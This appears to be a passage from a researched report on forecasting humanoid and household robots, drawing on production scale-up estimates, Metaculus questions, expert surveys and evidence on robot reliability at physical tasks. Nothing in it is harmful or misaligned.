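Robot forecasts have to account for manufacturing, which software forecasts can mostly ignore. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how quickly companies could build robots if demand suddenly became enormous. It first uses past surges in production (the outside view), then factories and parts (the inside view).

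They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Continuing that trend would give about 75 million a year in 2031, but they don't trust it. Production is still tiny, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. At the other extreme, robotic arms are a mature product, with about 570,000 made in 2025 and production doubling every eight years.

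They take their examples of past surges mainly from wars. US fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the war multiplied the yearly growth factor by about 2.2. For Soviet tank production, the multiplier was about 1.4. They treat 1.4 to 2.2 as the range from the most comparable cases and apply it to robots, assuming that demand jumps at the end of 2027.

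For humanoids, they assume that by then growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, and production has reached about 200,000 a year. They then assume growth speeds up to 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year. After three years, production reaches about 9 million to 34 million humanoids a year, which they round to 10 million to 30 million. The top of the range assumes faster growth than in any of their wartime cases, including US synthetic rubber production, which grew 4.65-fold a year from almost nothing.

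The forecast depends heavily on which cases are used. Annual growth in the production of small piloted drones for the war in Ukraine rose from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold, a speed-up of only about 1.2. Using that case alone would give a forecast of about 5 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, while using synthetic rubber alone would give an implausibly high figure of more than 300 million.

The inside view gives lower numbers:

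| | Made in 2025 | Yearly rate at the end of 2030, from past surges | Yearly rate at the end of 2030, from factories and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 15–60 million | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 150–600 million | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

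Factories account for part of the difference. With unlimited money, a company could probably build one in six to nine months in China. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, though converting an existing car plant would take six to ten months. Companies would therefore spend most of 2028 building capacity. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Their calculation depends on the optimistic assumption that Agility's humanoid factory, RoboFab, will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. It now makes perhaps 150 to 500.

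The other limit is parts, mainly high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid in the study needs six, so even if all of them went into humanoids, companies could build only about 500,000 a year. In the study's forecast, reducer output grows at least fourfold by 2030, and 10 to 30 times if demand surges. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers each, although the first useful jobs, such as warehouse work, may not require such hands.

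The study's 2030 figures all apply only if robots become useful enough to cause the surge by the end of 2027. A forecaster who thinks that has a 20% chance of happening should give a far lower median for 2030. The study is most useful for ruling out outcomes. If the surge comes at the end of 2027 and ordinary human managers and workers run the factories, tens of millions of humanoids a year by 2030 would be very surprising.

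### Professional forecasters on manual labor

Metaculus has asked how many Americans will work as laborers and movers in 2027, 2030 and 2035, compared with 2025. Five of its Pro Forecasters answered this and similar questions. According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, Pro Forecasters have top scores on at least 75 questions with known outcomes and a record of clear explanations. Metaculus picks them for accuracy rather than for knowledge of robots, which is similar to how superforecasters are chosen, though they may not be superforecasters in LEAP's sense.

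Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* quotes three superforecasters. Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental because they are slow and costly, use a lot of energy and have immature perception and dexterity. He sees almost unlimited potential once the technology matures, however. Yann Riviere, presumably the co-author of the Epoch AI study, points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a great many robots. Nathan Metzger is much bolder and considers it nearly inevitable that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030.

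Metzger and Riviere could both be right, because a robot can be on sale long before it has replaced many people. Suppose each humanoid replaced one worker. Replacing half of the 7 million American workers in this group would take more than a year of the world's production at the rate Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030, even if every robot went to these jobs. A robot that worked around the clock at human speed could cover three shifts, which would cut the number needed to about a third.

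A fourth Pro Forecaster, Patrick Molgaard, uses photo processing as a reference class. According to Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, employment of photographic process workers took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half, even though digital photography had already made most of their work obsolete. That decline of about 13% a year is probably closer to an upper limit for movers than to a typical rate, at least in the early years, because digital cameras were already widespread in 2010, while companies have yet to build robots that can do movers' work.

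These forecasters still don't assume that physical jobs are safe. Warehouse work is so physical that it scores low when researchers measure how much a job's tasks overlap with what generative AI does well, but the Metaculus forecasters expect robots to start displacing warehouse workers by 2035. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* lists leasing as one factor that could speed this up, since companies may lease robots to customers who would otherwise have to buy them.

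### Which past to use

The method's weakest point is the choice of reference class. Forecasters who agree to use Waymo's history still have to decide which part of it to use. Waymo's trips tripled in 2025 to 15 million, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). That was about 0.30% of all US ride-hailing trips, if the institute's estimate of 13.6 million a day still holds. Weekly rides doubled from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026. Hubbard reports that rides in California in September 2026 were only 50% higher than a year earlier.

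Starting from 0.30% in 2025, each rate leads to a very different date:

| Growth per year | Taken from | Share in 2030 | Share reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | California, September 2025 to September 2026 | 2% | Late 2035 |
| 2-fold | Weekly rides, April 2025 to March 2026 | 10% | Mid-2031 |
| 3-fold | Annual trips, 2024 to 2025 | 73% | Spring 2029 |

The dates are more than six years apart, though all three rates come from the recent record of one company. The lowest and highest rates are both doubtful. California's figure leaves out growth in other states, and Waymo stopped using the state's freeways for more than two months in 2026. Limits on demand and manufacturing would soon slow a yearly tripling, and an S-curve with a 100% ceiling would lower the 73% to about 42%. If the yearly doubling from April 2025 continued, Waymo would be giving about 800,000 rides a week nationwide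 at the end of 2026, compared with about 357,000 in California in September.

A forecaster can use several reference classes at once by giving each a weight. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to the slow rate, 40% to doubling and 30% to tripling with an S-curve. The low estimate for 2030 would be 2%, the median 10% and the high 42%. That range is wider than the typical superforecaster's, which ran from 4% to 20%. Superforecasters may have had good reasons to rule out very fast growth, but a narrow range can also come from settling on one reference class too early.

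Forecasting is harder when the technology has changed so much that no past rate applies, as in the Millennium Prize question. Mayland estimated that the seven problems had been open for an average of about 100 years, or 700 years in total, and that mathematicians had solved one in that time. At that rate, the chance of solving one of the six still open in 2025 by 2030 is about 4%, because six problems over five years add up to 30 years. But mathematicians worked without modern AI for most of that time, so the rate is a poor guide to how soon AI might help solve another.

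The same problem could arise with robots. The eight-year doubling time of robotic arms comes from machines that mostly repeat programmed movements in factories. If a model trained on broad data let the same arm do hundreds of unfamiliar jobs, demand for arms would change and the old rate would be a poor guide to future growth. Superforecasters have underestimated AI on several benchmarks, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

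Superforecasters treat the base rate only as a starting point. Mayland gave AI a 40% chance on the Millennium question by 2030, ten times the past rate and about twice the median of either group. The biggest influence on that forecast was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, so Mayland had to judge how far to trust him. When a forecast moves that far from the base rate, it depends mainly on how well the forecaster judges specialists' claims, and a record of accuracy on geopolitical questions is less direct evidence of that skill.

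Superforecasters can also reply that optimism about physical products has often run ahead of events. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor and MacDuffie, 2017), which describes a forecasting tournament on electric and self-driving vehicles, reports that 2016 fell well short of what advocates of electric cars had hoped. Unlike a proof, a taxi service needs a factory and a permit in every new market. Better AI could shorten some steps, for example by letting cars handle a new city without months of local preparation. It would do less to speed up regulatory approval or the construction of a gear factory, so past rates for those steps are more likely to hold.

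## What specialists know, and why they disagree among themselves

A forecaster who starts from past rates still has to judge whether robots are about to become much more capable. Specialists disagree about this, mainly because they disagree about whether robots can learn physical skills from large amounts of data, as chatbots learned language. Those who think so tend to give early dates for capable robots. Those who give late dates say that nobody has enough data yet, and that hands, batteries and reliability would hold robots back even with enough data.

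### The case for early dates

Engineers used to program a robot for one job or train it on that job alone. The leading companies now start from a robot foundation model, which learns from broad data before engineers adapt it to particular tasks. They commonly begin with a model trained on images and text, so it can recognize a mug and understand an instruction to put it in the sink. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, often steered by a person using remote control. Each recording pairs camera images with the movements that followed, and the model learns to predict those movements. For a difficult task, they usually also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of that task.

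Epoch AI's 2026 review of what robots can do describes several other starting points. 1X, which makes a household humanoid, derives the robot's movements from a model that generates video. SkildAI trains in simulation on robots of many shapes, while Generalist AI uses a large collection of recordings from real robots. All these companies expect broad training to produce better robots than training from scratch on each task.

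The Toyota Research Institute tested this directly by comparing a fine-tuned foundation model with models that had each learned a single task, in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The foundation model did as well or better on nearly every task. Language models reached the same point in the 2010s and then improved very rapidly. If robots are now at that point, they could improve much faster over the next few years. But about 96% of Toyota's trials took place in simulation, which is an imperfect substitute for handling real objects. Epoch AI also points out that every leading company working on the hardest tasks uses a foundation model. This is weaker evidence, because the companies could all be following the same fashion.

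Broad training should also help with transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects, places and tasks that were not in its training data. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained a model on data from about 104 homes. In homes it had never seen, the model did almost as well as one trained in those homes. A later model from the company can fold 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. The company has also taught robots new skills from little data. For most of a set of difficult tasks, such as unlocking a door with a key, it collected less than nine hours of examples per task. The robots succeeded only about 52% of the time, but an optimist would expect more data to raise that figure.

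Prices have fallen too. Humanoids sold for as much as $200,000 on average in 2024, according to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*. Epoch AI lists a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree at $13,500 and 1X's household robot, Neo, at $20,000.

Robots may not need to match human speed, either. Epoch AI finds that they are typically three to ten times slower than people but argues that working 20 hours a day makes up for it. That is roughly true for the fastest of these robots, which would do 6.7 hours of human work in that time, nearly a full shift, but the slowest would do only two hours' worth. The argument works better for homes, where few people mind if the laundry takes several hours.

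### The case for late dates

According to The Robot Report, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a "100,000-year data gap" will keep robots from learning as quickly as chatbots did. To calculate the gap, he estimated how long a person would take to read all the text on the internet, according to *Robots are not ready to steal our jobs*.

Stanford University's figures allow a rough comparison of the training data for language models and robots. Meta trained a version of its Llama language model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, a person reading without a break would need about 86,000 years to read them all. The largest robot dataset that Stanford lists has about a million episodes, each a recording of one task. If each episode lasts a minute, watching them all would take less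 than two years.

The comparison probably exaggerates the problem. A minute of video contains far more information than a minute of reading, and companies have recordings that they don't publish. Foundation models have also already learned a lot about everyday objects from images and text, although they can't learn from text exactly how hard to grip an egg.

Robots could also collect the missing data themselves. A fleet of 100,000 working around the clock would record 100,000 years of experience in a year. But companies would have to put them to work before they were good at much. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers worldwide made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, but most have limited autonomy and would provide little data on skilled handling.

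Simulated data is cheaper than real recordings, but Stanford warns that simulations often miss the complexity of the physical world and favor situations their designers prepared for. This is a bigger problem for handling objects than for moving around on wheels or legs. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimeters off course without harm, as Epoch AI notes, but the same error matters when it reaches for a glass. Handling objects also involves contact forces, and a robot without force sensors can only infer from camera images whether a key has caught in a lock.

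This helps explain why robots seem both athletic and clumsy. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Goldberg says that robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a human but still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. Google DeepMind has had some success with shoelaces, however. It trained a robot that laced shoes 70% of the time on an easy version of the task, after 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time on a messier version, after 3,000.

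People who see only a robot's backflips may assume that its hands are just as good. Stanford quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is known for putting dates on his predictions. He argues that a robot's appearance leads people to expect a certain level of ability, and a humanoid looks as if it could do anything a person can.

Better AI would not solve all the hardware problems. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, and Stanford lists battery life, wasted energy, cost and safety among the main barriers to humanoids in homes. Short battery life also weakens the argument about speed, because a robot that has to recharge every two hours can't work 20 hours a day. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours, but they struggle on slopes and rough ground.

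### Why 99% is not enough

Many chores consist of a long series of small steps, and one mistake can spoil the whole job. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent of one another, its chance of completing $n$ steps without a mistake is

$$P = p^n$$

Suppose clearing up after dinner takes 50 steps, such as picking up a plate, scraping it and placing it in the rack. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish without a mistake only about 60% of the time, because $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$. If it does the job every evening, it will fail nearly three times a week.

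| Success at each step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

To complete the job 99% of the time, the robot would have to succeed at 99.98% of steps, which means making mistakes about 50 times less often than a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps.

The formula underestimates how often a robot that can correct its mistakes will complete the job. If the robot notices every error and can retry the failed step once, with the same 99% chance of success, it completes the job 99.5% of the time. But some errors, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone. If half of all errors are like this, the robot completes the job about 78% of the time. Retries also help less when the same problem affects both attempts, since a robot that fails to grip an oddly shaped pan will probably fail again.

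Cooking is especially unforgiving because a robot can't fix overcooked pasta. Warehouse picking is much more forgiving because each item is a separate job. A robot that is 99% reliable fails on ten items in a thousand, and a worker can deal with those ten without affecting the rest.

Specialists can therefore watch the same demonstration and predict very different dates. A robot that gets 95% of steps right looks almost finished, but an engineer who wants to sell it for 50-step chores has to cut its error rate from 5% to about 0.02%, a factor of 250. The date depends heavily on how long each tenfold improvement takes.

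### What robots can do now

Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks and judged how close robots are to doing each one in the real world. For each task, it considered the best robot that works without human control, whatever its shape.

| Task | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect cables and seabeds underwater | In regular commercial use | Probably well above 99% reliable, judging by years of use |
| Pick and move varied warehouse items | In regular commercial use | Over 99% reliable, at close to human speed |
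| Deliver food | Pilot | Real customers in small zones; wheeled robots sometimes get stuck |
| Take a person through a large building | Pilot | Robots work in airports and hospitals, but none does the whole task |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | 95% accurate over an hour; four times slower than a worker |
| Fold basic laundry | Works in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
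| Tidy a bedroom | Works in the lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Limited, even in the lab | Robots load dishwashers and wipe counters, but none does the whole job |
| Insert keys, laces and other small objects | Limited, even in the lab | Three to five times slower than people; 83% success at threading laces |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Limited, even in the lab | 100% success with four rigid plugs in the open, at 27 seconds each |
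| Water plants | Limited, even in the lab | At least half of human speed, but with spills |
| Take out the trash | Limited, even in the lab | About ten times slower than a person; no robot has closed the bag |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | A robot has made a sandwich, but none has made pasta or a salad |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |

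Robots already do all three navigation tasks commercially, at least in pilots, but only one of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects. The clearest example of the gap between experts and superforecasters concerns driverless taxis, which mostly have to navigate. The experts' higher forecasts for taxis are therefore a poor guide to what they, or roboticists, expect of robots that handle objects.

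Even the one handling task that robots do regularly has limits. Amazon's Vulcan, which stows and picks items as delicate as a bag of Skittles, works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle something. Blue Jay, which Amazon introduced in 2025, could handle only 75% of the items in the company's warehouses, according to The Robot Report (2026).

Many of the figures come from companies with robots to sell, and some are hard to interpret. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help and a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. The company put its speed at about 60% of a person's, but 850 napkins in 24 hours is about one every 100 seconds, which would mean a person needs a full minute per napkin. Either the folds were elaborate or the 60% figure excludes something. The company's commercial work is better evidence. Its robots folded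 more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check.

Whether robots can fold laundry depends on the standard. Epoch AI allowed the robot to be ten times slower than a person and excluded shirts that need unbuttoning first. Robots from Physical Intelligence and the humanoid maker Figure fold towels about five times slower than a person, and Physical Intelligence's robot is at least ten times slower with jeans. Robots still can't meet a stricter standard, such as keeping up with a shop assistant.

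Around the time of the review, in late 2025, 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo and planned the first deliveries to American homes for 2026. But deliveries alone would not show that robots can do chores unaided. Epoch AI notes that Neo did not seem to be acting autonomously in a video of it watering plants.

### What different specialists expect

Surveys of "experts" on robots have covered AI researchers, robotics engineers and people who study or invest in technology. The answers are hard to compare because the surveys asked different questions, but they show that a forecaster's choice of specialists matters.

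The largest of these surveys is of AI researchers. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues, none of which specializes in robotics. That was 15% of those they contacted. Each respondent gave dates for four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Four of the tasks were clearly physical:

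- fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee;
- assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, using general-purpose robot hardware;
- beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometer city race, on two legs;
- install the electrical wiring in a new home.

The researchers gave each of the first three at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, or by 2033. They gave the wiring a 50% chance within 17 years, according to the preprint of the same study (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

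The date for laundry is open to some doubt, because researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots to manage it by about 2021, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. But the researchers did not simply extend their excitement about chatbots to robots. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey, and the date by which respondents saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier. The dates for laundry and LEGO moved by less than a year, which could easily be chance. The date for the race moved about three and a half years earlier.

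24 Техно's *Опитування SoftServe показало, коли роботи стануть частиною повсякденного життя* reports that in 2026 the technology company SoftServe asked 61 engineers on its own robotics team a different question, which was when robots would become a normal part of life in ordinary households. Of the engineers, 44% said in five to ten years and 41% said in more than ten, so the median answer was around ten years. They named all-purpose humanoids and machines that could replace skilled workers, such as electricians, among the hardest robots to build.

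Capital's *Robotul de grădinărit, următorul electrocasnic care ar putea ajunge în casele românilor* describes the question as one about robots that can do several kinds of housework. That reading is more plausible, since robot vacuum cleaners are already common. Capital also gives the respondents' seniority in percentages that add up to 61. These are probably numbers of people, in which case 33 of the 61 were senior engineers or above. SoftServe cautions that the poll does not represent the industry.

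Respondents to a survey by the design firm StudioRed seem much more hopeful. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that 53.7% of them thought robots able to adjust to new tasks and surroundings without constant human control would be achievable within five years. But being achievable is a much lower standard than being common in homes.

The largest group of roboticists gave its opinion at a conference in China, where a panel debated whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. According to Nautilus, about 80% of the 3,000 attendees voted no. A large majority was against the idea before the debate, and the arguments increased that majority. Goldberg, who took part, co-wrote an account of the debate for *Science Robotics*.

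The vote is weaker evidence than it seems that the voters expect capable robots to arrive late. Someone who saw a 40% chance of humanoids replacing most workers by 2050 would still vote no. So would someone who expected very capable robots on wheels. One panelist, Andra Keay, argued from the history of cars and other inventions that new technology tends not to reduce overall employment. A roboticist who agreed could expect excellent humanoids by 2035 and still vote no. Another panelist argued that humanoids would cost more than human workers, especially in places such as China, but cost is also a separate matter from capability.

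*The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller and more detailed study of housework. Between September 2020 and June 2021, the researchers asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan what percentage of the time now spent on each of 17 household tasks could be automated in five and ten years. The experts came from universities, corporate laboratories, start-ups, and business fields such as venture capital and marketing. They then saw a summary of everyone's estimates, with explanations from those who had given the highest and lowest, and could revise their own. All but eight revised their estimates, but a good deal of disagreement remained.

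On average, the experts expected 39% of the time spent on housework and care to be automatable within ten years. The figure was 59% for grocery shopping, 47% for washing dishes, 44% for ironing and folding, and 21% for the physical care of children. Individual experts' averages ranged from 9% to 72%.

The five-year forecasts have now come due. The experts expected 32% of cooking time to be automatable by 2025 or 2026. That looks too high, since Epoch AI found no robot that could make a pasta dish. But nobody has measured the true percentage, and "automation" in this study could mean any use of AI, not just robots.

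The estimates also varied with the experts' nationality and gender. British men gave an average ten-year estimate of 46%, British women and Japanese women each gave 38%, and Japanese men gave 35%. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men may see little demand for household machines because many of them do almost no housework. The researchers had asked the experts to consider only what was technically possible, but many also considered cost and whether people would accept a machine, for example to look after a child.

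Few of LEAP's experts are likely to be roboticists, so its "expert" median may not reflect what roboticists think. If LEAP's experts expect household robots sooner than superforecasters do, roboticists might well agree with the superforecasters.

### Selection, money and inside knowledge

People who think robots have little future rarely make a career of building them, so roboticists are partly self-selected for optimism. Many also work for companies that need investors. Both are good reasons to suspect that specialists' predicted dates are too early, but the evidence is mixed on whether these factors have much effect.

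People who sell or finance robots often make bold forecasts. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, believe that humanoids will be performing surgery or serving as butlers within a few years, according to The Robot Report. OODA Loop's *Why the humanoid workforce is running late* reports that Bank of America predicts a billion humanoids at work by 2050. The same article reports that the roboticist Daniela Rus told a robotics expo in Boston that, contrary to popular belief, large fleets of humanoids are not yet doing useful work in factories and warehouses.

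Surveys can have a commercial purpose too. Intel's *Six in 10 Leaders Bet Big on Robots* (2026) reports a survey the company commissioned, in which six in ten senior leaders and specialists expected their organizations to be running fleets of robots within five years. Only 40% had a formal strategy for a workforce of people and robots, so some of those expectations may be little more than hopes.

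People with a stake in the robot industry are not always optimistic. Koetsier reports in *Humanoids and manufacturing* that Jeff Burnstein, who heads the main trade association for automation companies in North America, expects humanoids to become common in factories and warehouses within a decade, but probably not in homes anytime soon.

In the housework study, experts in business gave an average ten-year estimate of 42%, academics 40%, and people in corporate laboratories and start-ups 35%. If money were the main cause of optimism, the last group's estimate should have been well above the academics', since start-up staff often own shares in their companies. Experience of getting machines to work may have made this group more cautious. However, the differences are small for a sample of 65, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues do not describe them as statistically significant. Many of the business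 experts answered 50%, which may reflect indecision more than enthusiasm.

Grace and colleagues also checked their survey for bias by comparing random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among those who responded as among those who did not. If industry researchers expect human-level AI sooner, the survey's dates are slightly too late. But Grace and colleagues found few significant links between respondents' backgrounds and the dates they gave for human-level AI, and they reported none for working in industry. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when such AI would arrive, so the survey does not seem to have attracted mainly enthusiasts. These checks do not rule out a bias that nearly all AI researchers share.

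Roboticists could also have reasons to be too pessimistic. The Nautilus interviewer asked Goldberg whether the 3,000 people at the conference might have a blind spot, since their careers depend on others taking robotics seriously without hyping it enough to cause a backlash. Goldberg said no, because they work with robots and know the robots' limits. His answer is reasonable, but people with a blind spot would probably give it too.

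Optimists in industry can answer the charge of bias by pointing out that they see results before anyone else does. Epoch AI could review only what companies had made public, and a company may keep its best results private for months. LEAP probably loses some of this knowledge when panelists with inside information skip a question.

Insiders also see how often robots fail in attempts that companies don't publish. Epoch AI notes that most robot demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips, and some companies speed up the video. Inside knowledge could therefore make forecasts earlier or later. The SoftServe engineers and the laboratory and start-up staff in the housework study did not give especially early dates. But few of them, if any, are likely to have worked at the companies with the most advanced robots today, so they can't rule out a breakthrough there.

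An insider's forecast is more useful when it includes a date and something that outsiders can check. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in a 2026 lecture that two-legged robots would start doing useful work alongside human tradespeople by April 2028, according to UnHerd. Clark may know things about AI that outsiders don't, but Anthropic is not mainly a robotics company, so he may have less of an advantage in predicting progress on hardware such as motors and hands. The forecast has a clear deadline, but people could still disagree in 2028 about whether a robot that carries an electrician's tools is doing "useful work".

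## How the wording of a question changes the gap

Clark's "useful work" could mean one robot carrying tools on a building site or thousands of robots wiring houses. "Household robots arrive" is even vaguer. It can refer to at least five different events:

- Demonstration: a robot does a chore once, perhaps after many failed attempts.
- Reliable performance: it does the chore nearly every time, in homes it has never seen.
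- Product on sale: the public can buy one.
- Units produced: manufacturers have built some stated number.
- Share of work: robots do some stated percentage of the chore across a country.

The events do not have to happen in that order. 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo while people still had to control the robot remotely for many chores. The roboticist Brooks writes that getting a machine to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than first getting it to work and satisfying a few dozen customers.

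### Same robot, different dates

Carla, Dev and Erin are three more invented forecasters. The table shows the year by which each thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened.

| Event | Carla | Dev | Erin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot unloads a dishwasher in an unfamiliar home, on video | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| A robot does it 99% of the time without help | 2031 | 2031 | 2036 |
| Such a robot is on sale | 2032 | 2034 | 2036 |
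| Manufacturers have built a million of them | 2035 | 2042 | 2038 |
| Robots unload 10% of American dishwashers | 2040 | 2055 | 2040 |

Carla and Dev agree about what robots will be able to do, so a survey that asked only about reliability would find no difference between them. They are 15 years apart on the last row because they disagree about factories, prices and how many families want a machine in the kitchen. Carla and Erin agree on the last row, so a survey that asked only about the share of dishwashers would find no difference between them, even though their reasons differ. Erin thinks reliability will take five years longer than Carla does, but also that manufacturers will expand very quickly once they have a robot worth building.

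Real experts can differ in the way Carla and Dev do. In Karger and Kuusela's (2026) survey on AI and the US economy, most of the experts' disagreement about economic effects came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress.

The distinction also matters for the largest known gap between experts and superforecasters. LEAP's question about driverless taxis measures a share of work, while its question about eight-hour software tasks measures reliable performance. Superforecasters were more cautious than experts on the first and bolder on the second. They may doubt companies' ability to deploy machines more than they doubt the machines' abilities, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they gave much higher figures than experts for AI-discovered drugs' share of sales, which also measures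 deployment. The taxi gap is still a poor guide to how far apart the groups are on whether a robot can unload a dishwasher.

### Robots made and robots at work

Two of these measures, production and real-world use, can differ widely for humanoid robots. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) puts world production at more than 20,000 in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. About 10% of the 2025 robots went into real-world use. Most of the others went to research, data collection and entertainment.

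The market research firm's heading misstates this result by giving 10% as the increase in real-world use. In the text underneath, 10% is the share of units in real-world use, or about 2,000 robots, up from "dozens" in 2024. If "dozens" means 50, real-world use grew about 40-fold, faster than production. A forecaster who took the heading literally would wrongly conclude that demand for working humanoids had barely grown.

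"Real-world use" is a generous description of most of these projects, which were small trials that depended on government subsidies, strategic investors or supply-chain partners. Few had got beyond short demonstrations and small controlled operations. For 2025, a prediction that production would rise tenfold and a prediction that humanoids would do hardly any of the world's work would both have been right.

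Denain and Rivière estimated that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025, at least a fifth fewer than Interact Analysis estimated. If a question had asked whether manufacturers would make 18,000 humanoids that year, the answer would have depended on which estimate the resolution criteria named. About 75% of the robots went to customers in China, so a question about the number in American workplaces would also have had a much smaller answer than one about the number worldwide.

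Interact Analysis expects humanoids to take off commercially only after 2032, and shipments for real-world use to pass 700,000 in 2035, with revenue of about $15 billion. That requires growth of about 80% a year from about 2,000 in 2025. Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, assuming that robots become useful enough to cause a surge in demand by the end of 2027. Interact Analysis is forecasting what it thinks will happen, so both could be right if the surge doesn't come.

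### Robots on Metaculus

Metaculus has many questions about robots, and their dates vary enormously. These are the medians from late 2025:

| Question | What has to happen | Median date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO construction | A machine matches a kindergartner | March 2027 | 219 |
| "Tesla Bots" | US consumers can get one | May 2029 | 161 |
| Household robot | Someone develops a reliable and general one | August 2032 | 53 |
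| Diaper changing | A robot on sale to the public does it reliably and safely, unassisted | July 2041 | 18 |

The Tesla date comes from Metaculus (2024) and the others from Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024). The first and last dates are more than 14 years apart, though any of them could be reported as the arrival of capable robots. Some of the spread may reflect who answered, since different people forecast each question and only 18 forecast the diaper question. But the order makes sense, because a robot that drops a LEGO brick can try again, while nobody would accept a robot dropping a baby.

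The forecast date for the Tesla robot is three years earlier than the one for the household robot, because a robot can go on sale without being reliable or general-purpose. The same forecasters' dates imply about a 30% chance that US consumers will be able to get a Tesla robot by the end of 2027, but the forecast on a separate question was an 18% chance that Tesla would be mass-producing humanoids by then.

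A question about sales gave a result that is hard to reconcile with the others. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters expected 3.47 million humanoids to be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Starting from 20,000 in 2025, world production would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year to reach that total, even if every robot went to a home. Buyers would also have to buy millions of them before the date when other forecasters on the site expected a reliable household robot. The question is also flawed because it is due to resolve at the end of 2029, a year before the period it asks about ends.

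The question about a general-purpose robot for under $20,000 before 2030 has three conditions: the robot must be on sale, meet the price limit and be able to learn from video. Neo would narrowly fail on price, but Unitree's small humanoid would pass, so the ability to learn from video matters most. This could mean that an owner shows the robot a clip of someone folding a towel and it then folds towels. It could also mean that the manufacturer used video in training, a far lower standard that several companies may already meet.

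Forecasters seem to expect a lenient reading of the resolution criteria. Metaculus lists uncertainty about those criteria among the factors that make a yes more likely. The only factor it lists against a yes is that robots still need human remote control to learn complex tasks. The forecast rose from about 42% in late 2025 to 74% by mid-2026. Part of the rise probably reflects real progress, since one of the listed factors is a model that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. But people could also have raised their forecasts because they came to think that an existing robot would count.

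A reader might take 74% as the chance of a useful household robot by 2030, but the forecasts for the household robot itself were much lower. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that someone would develop one by late April 2029 and a 50% chance by August 2032. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, it is about 30% at the start of 2030. In late 2025, when the cheaper robot stood at 42%, the gap between the two questions was therefore about 12 percentage points. (The household question may have moved since then as well.)

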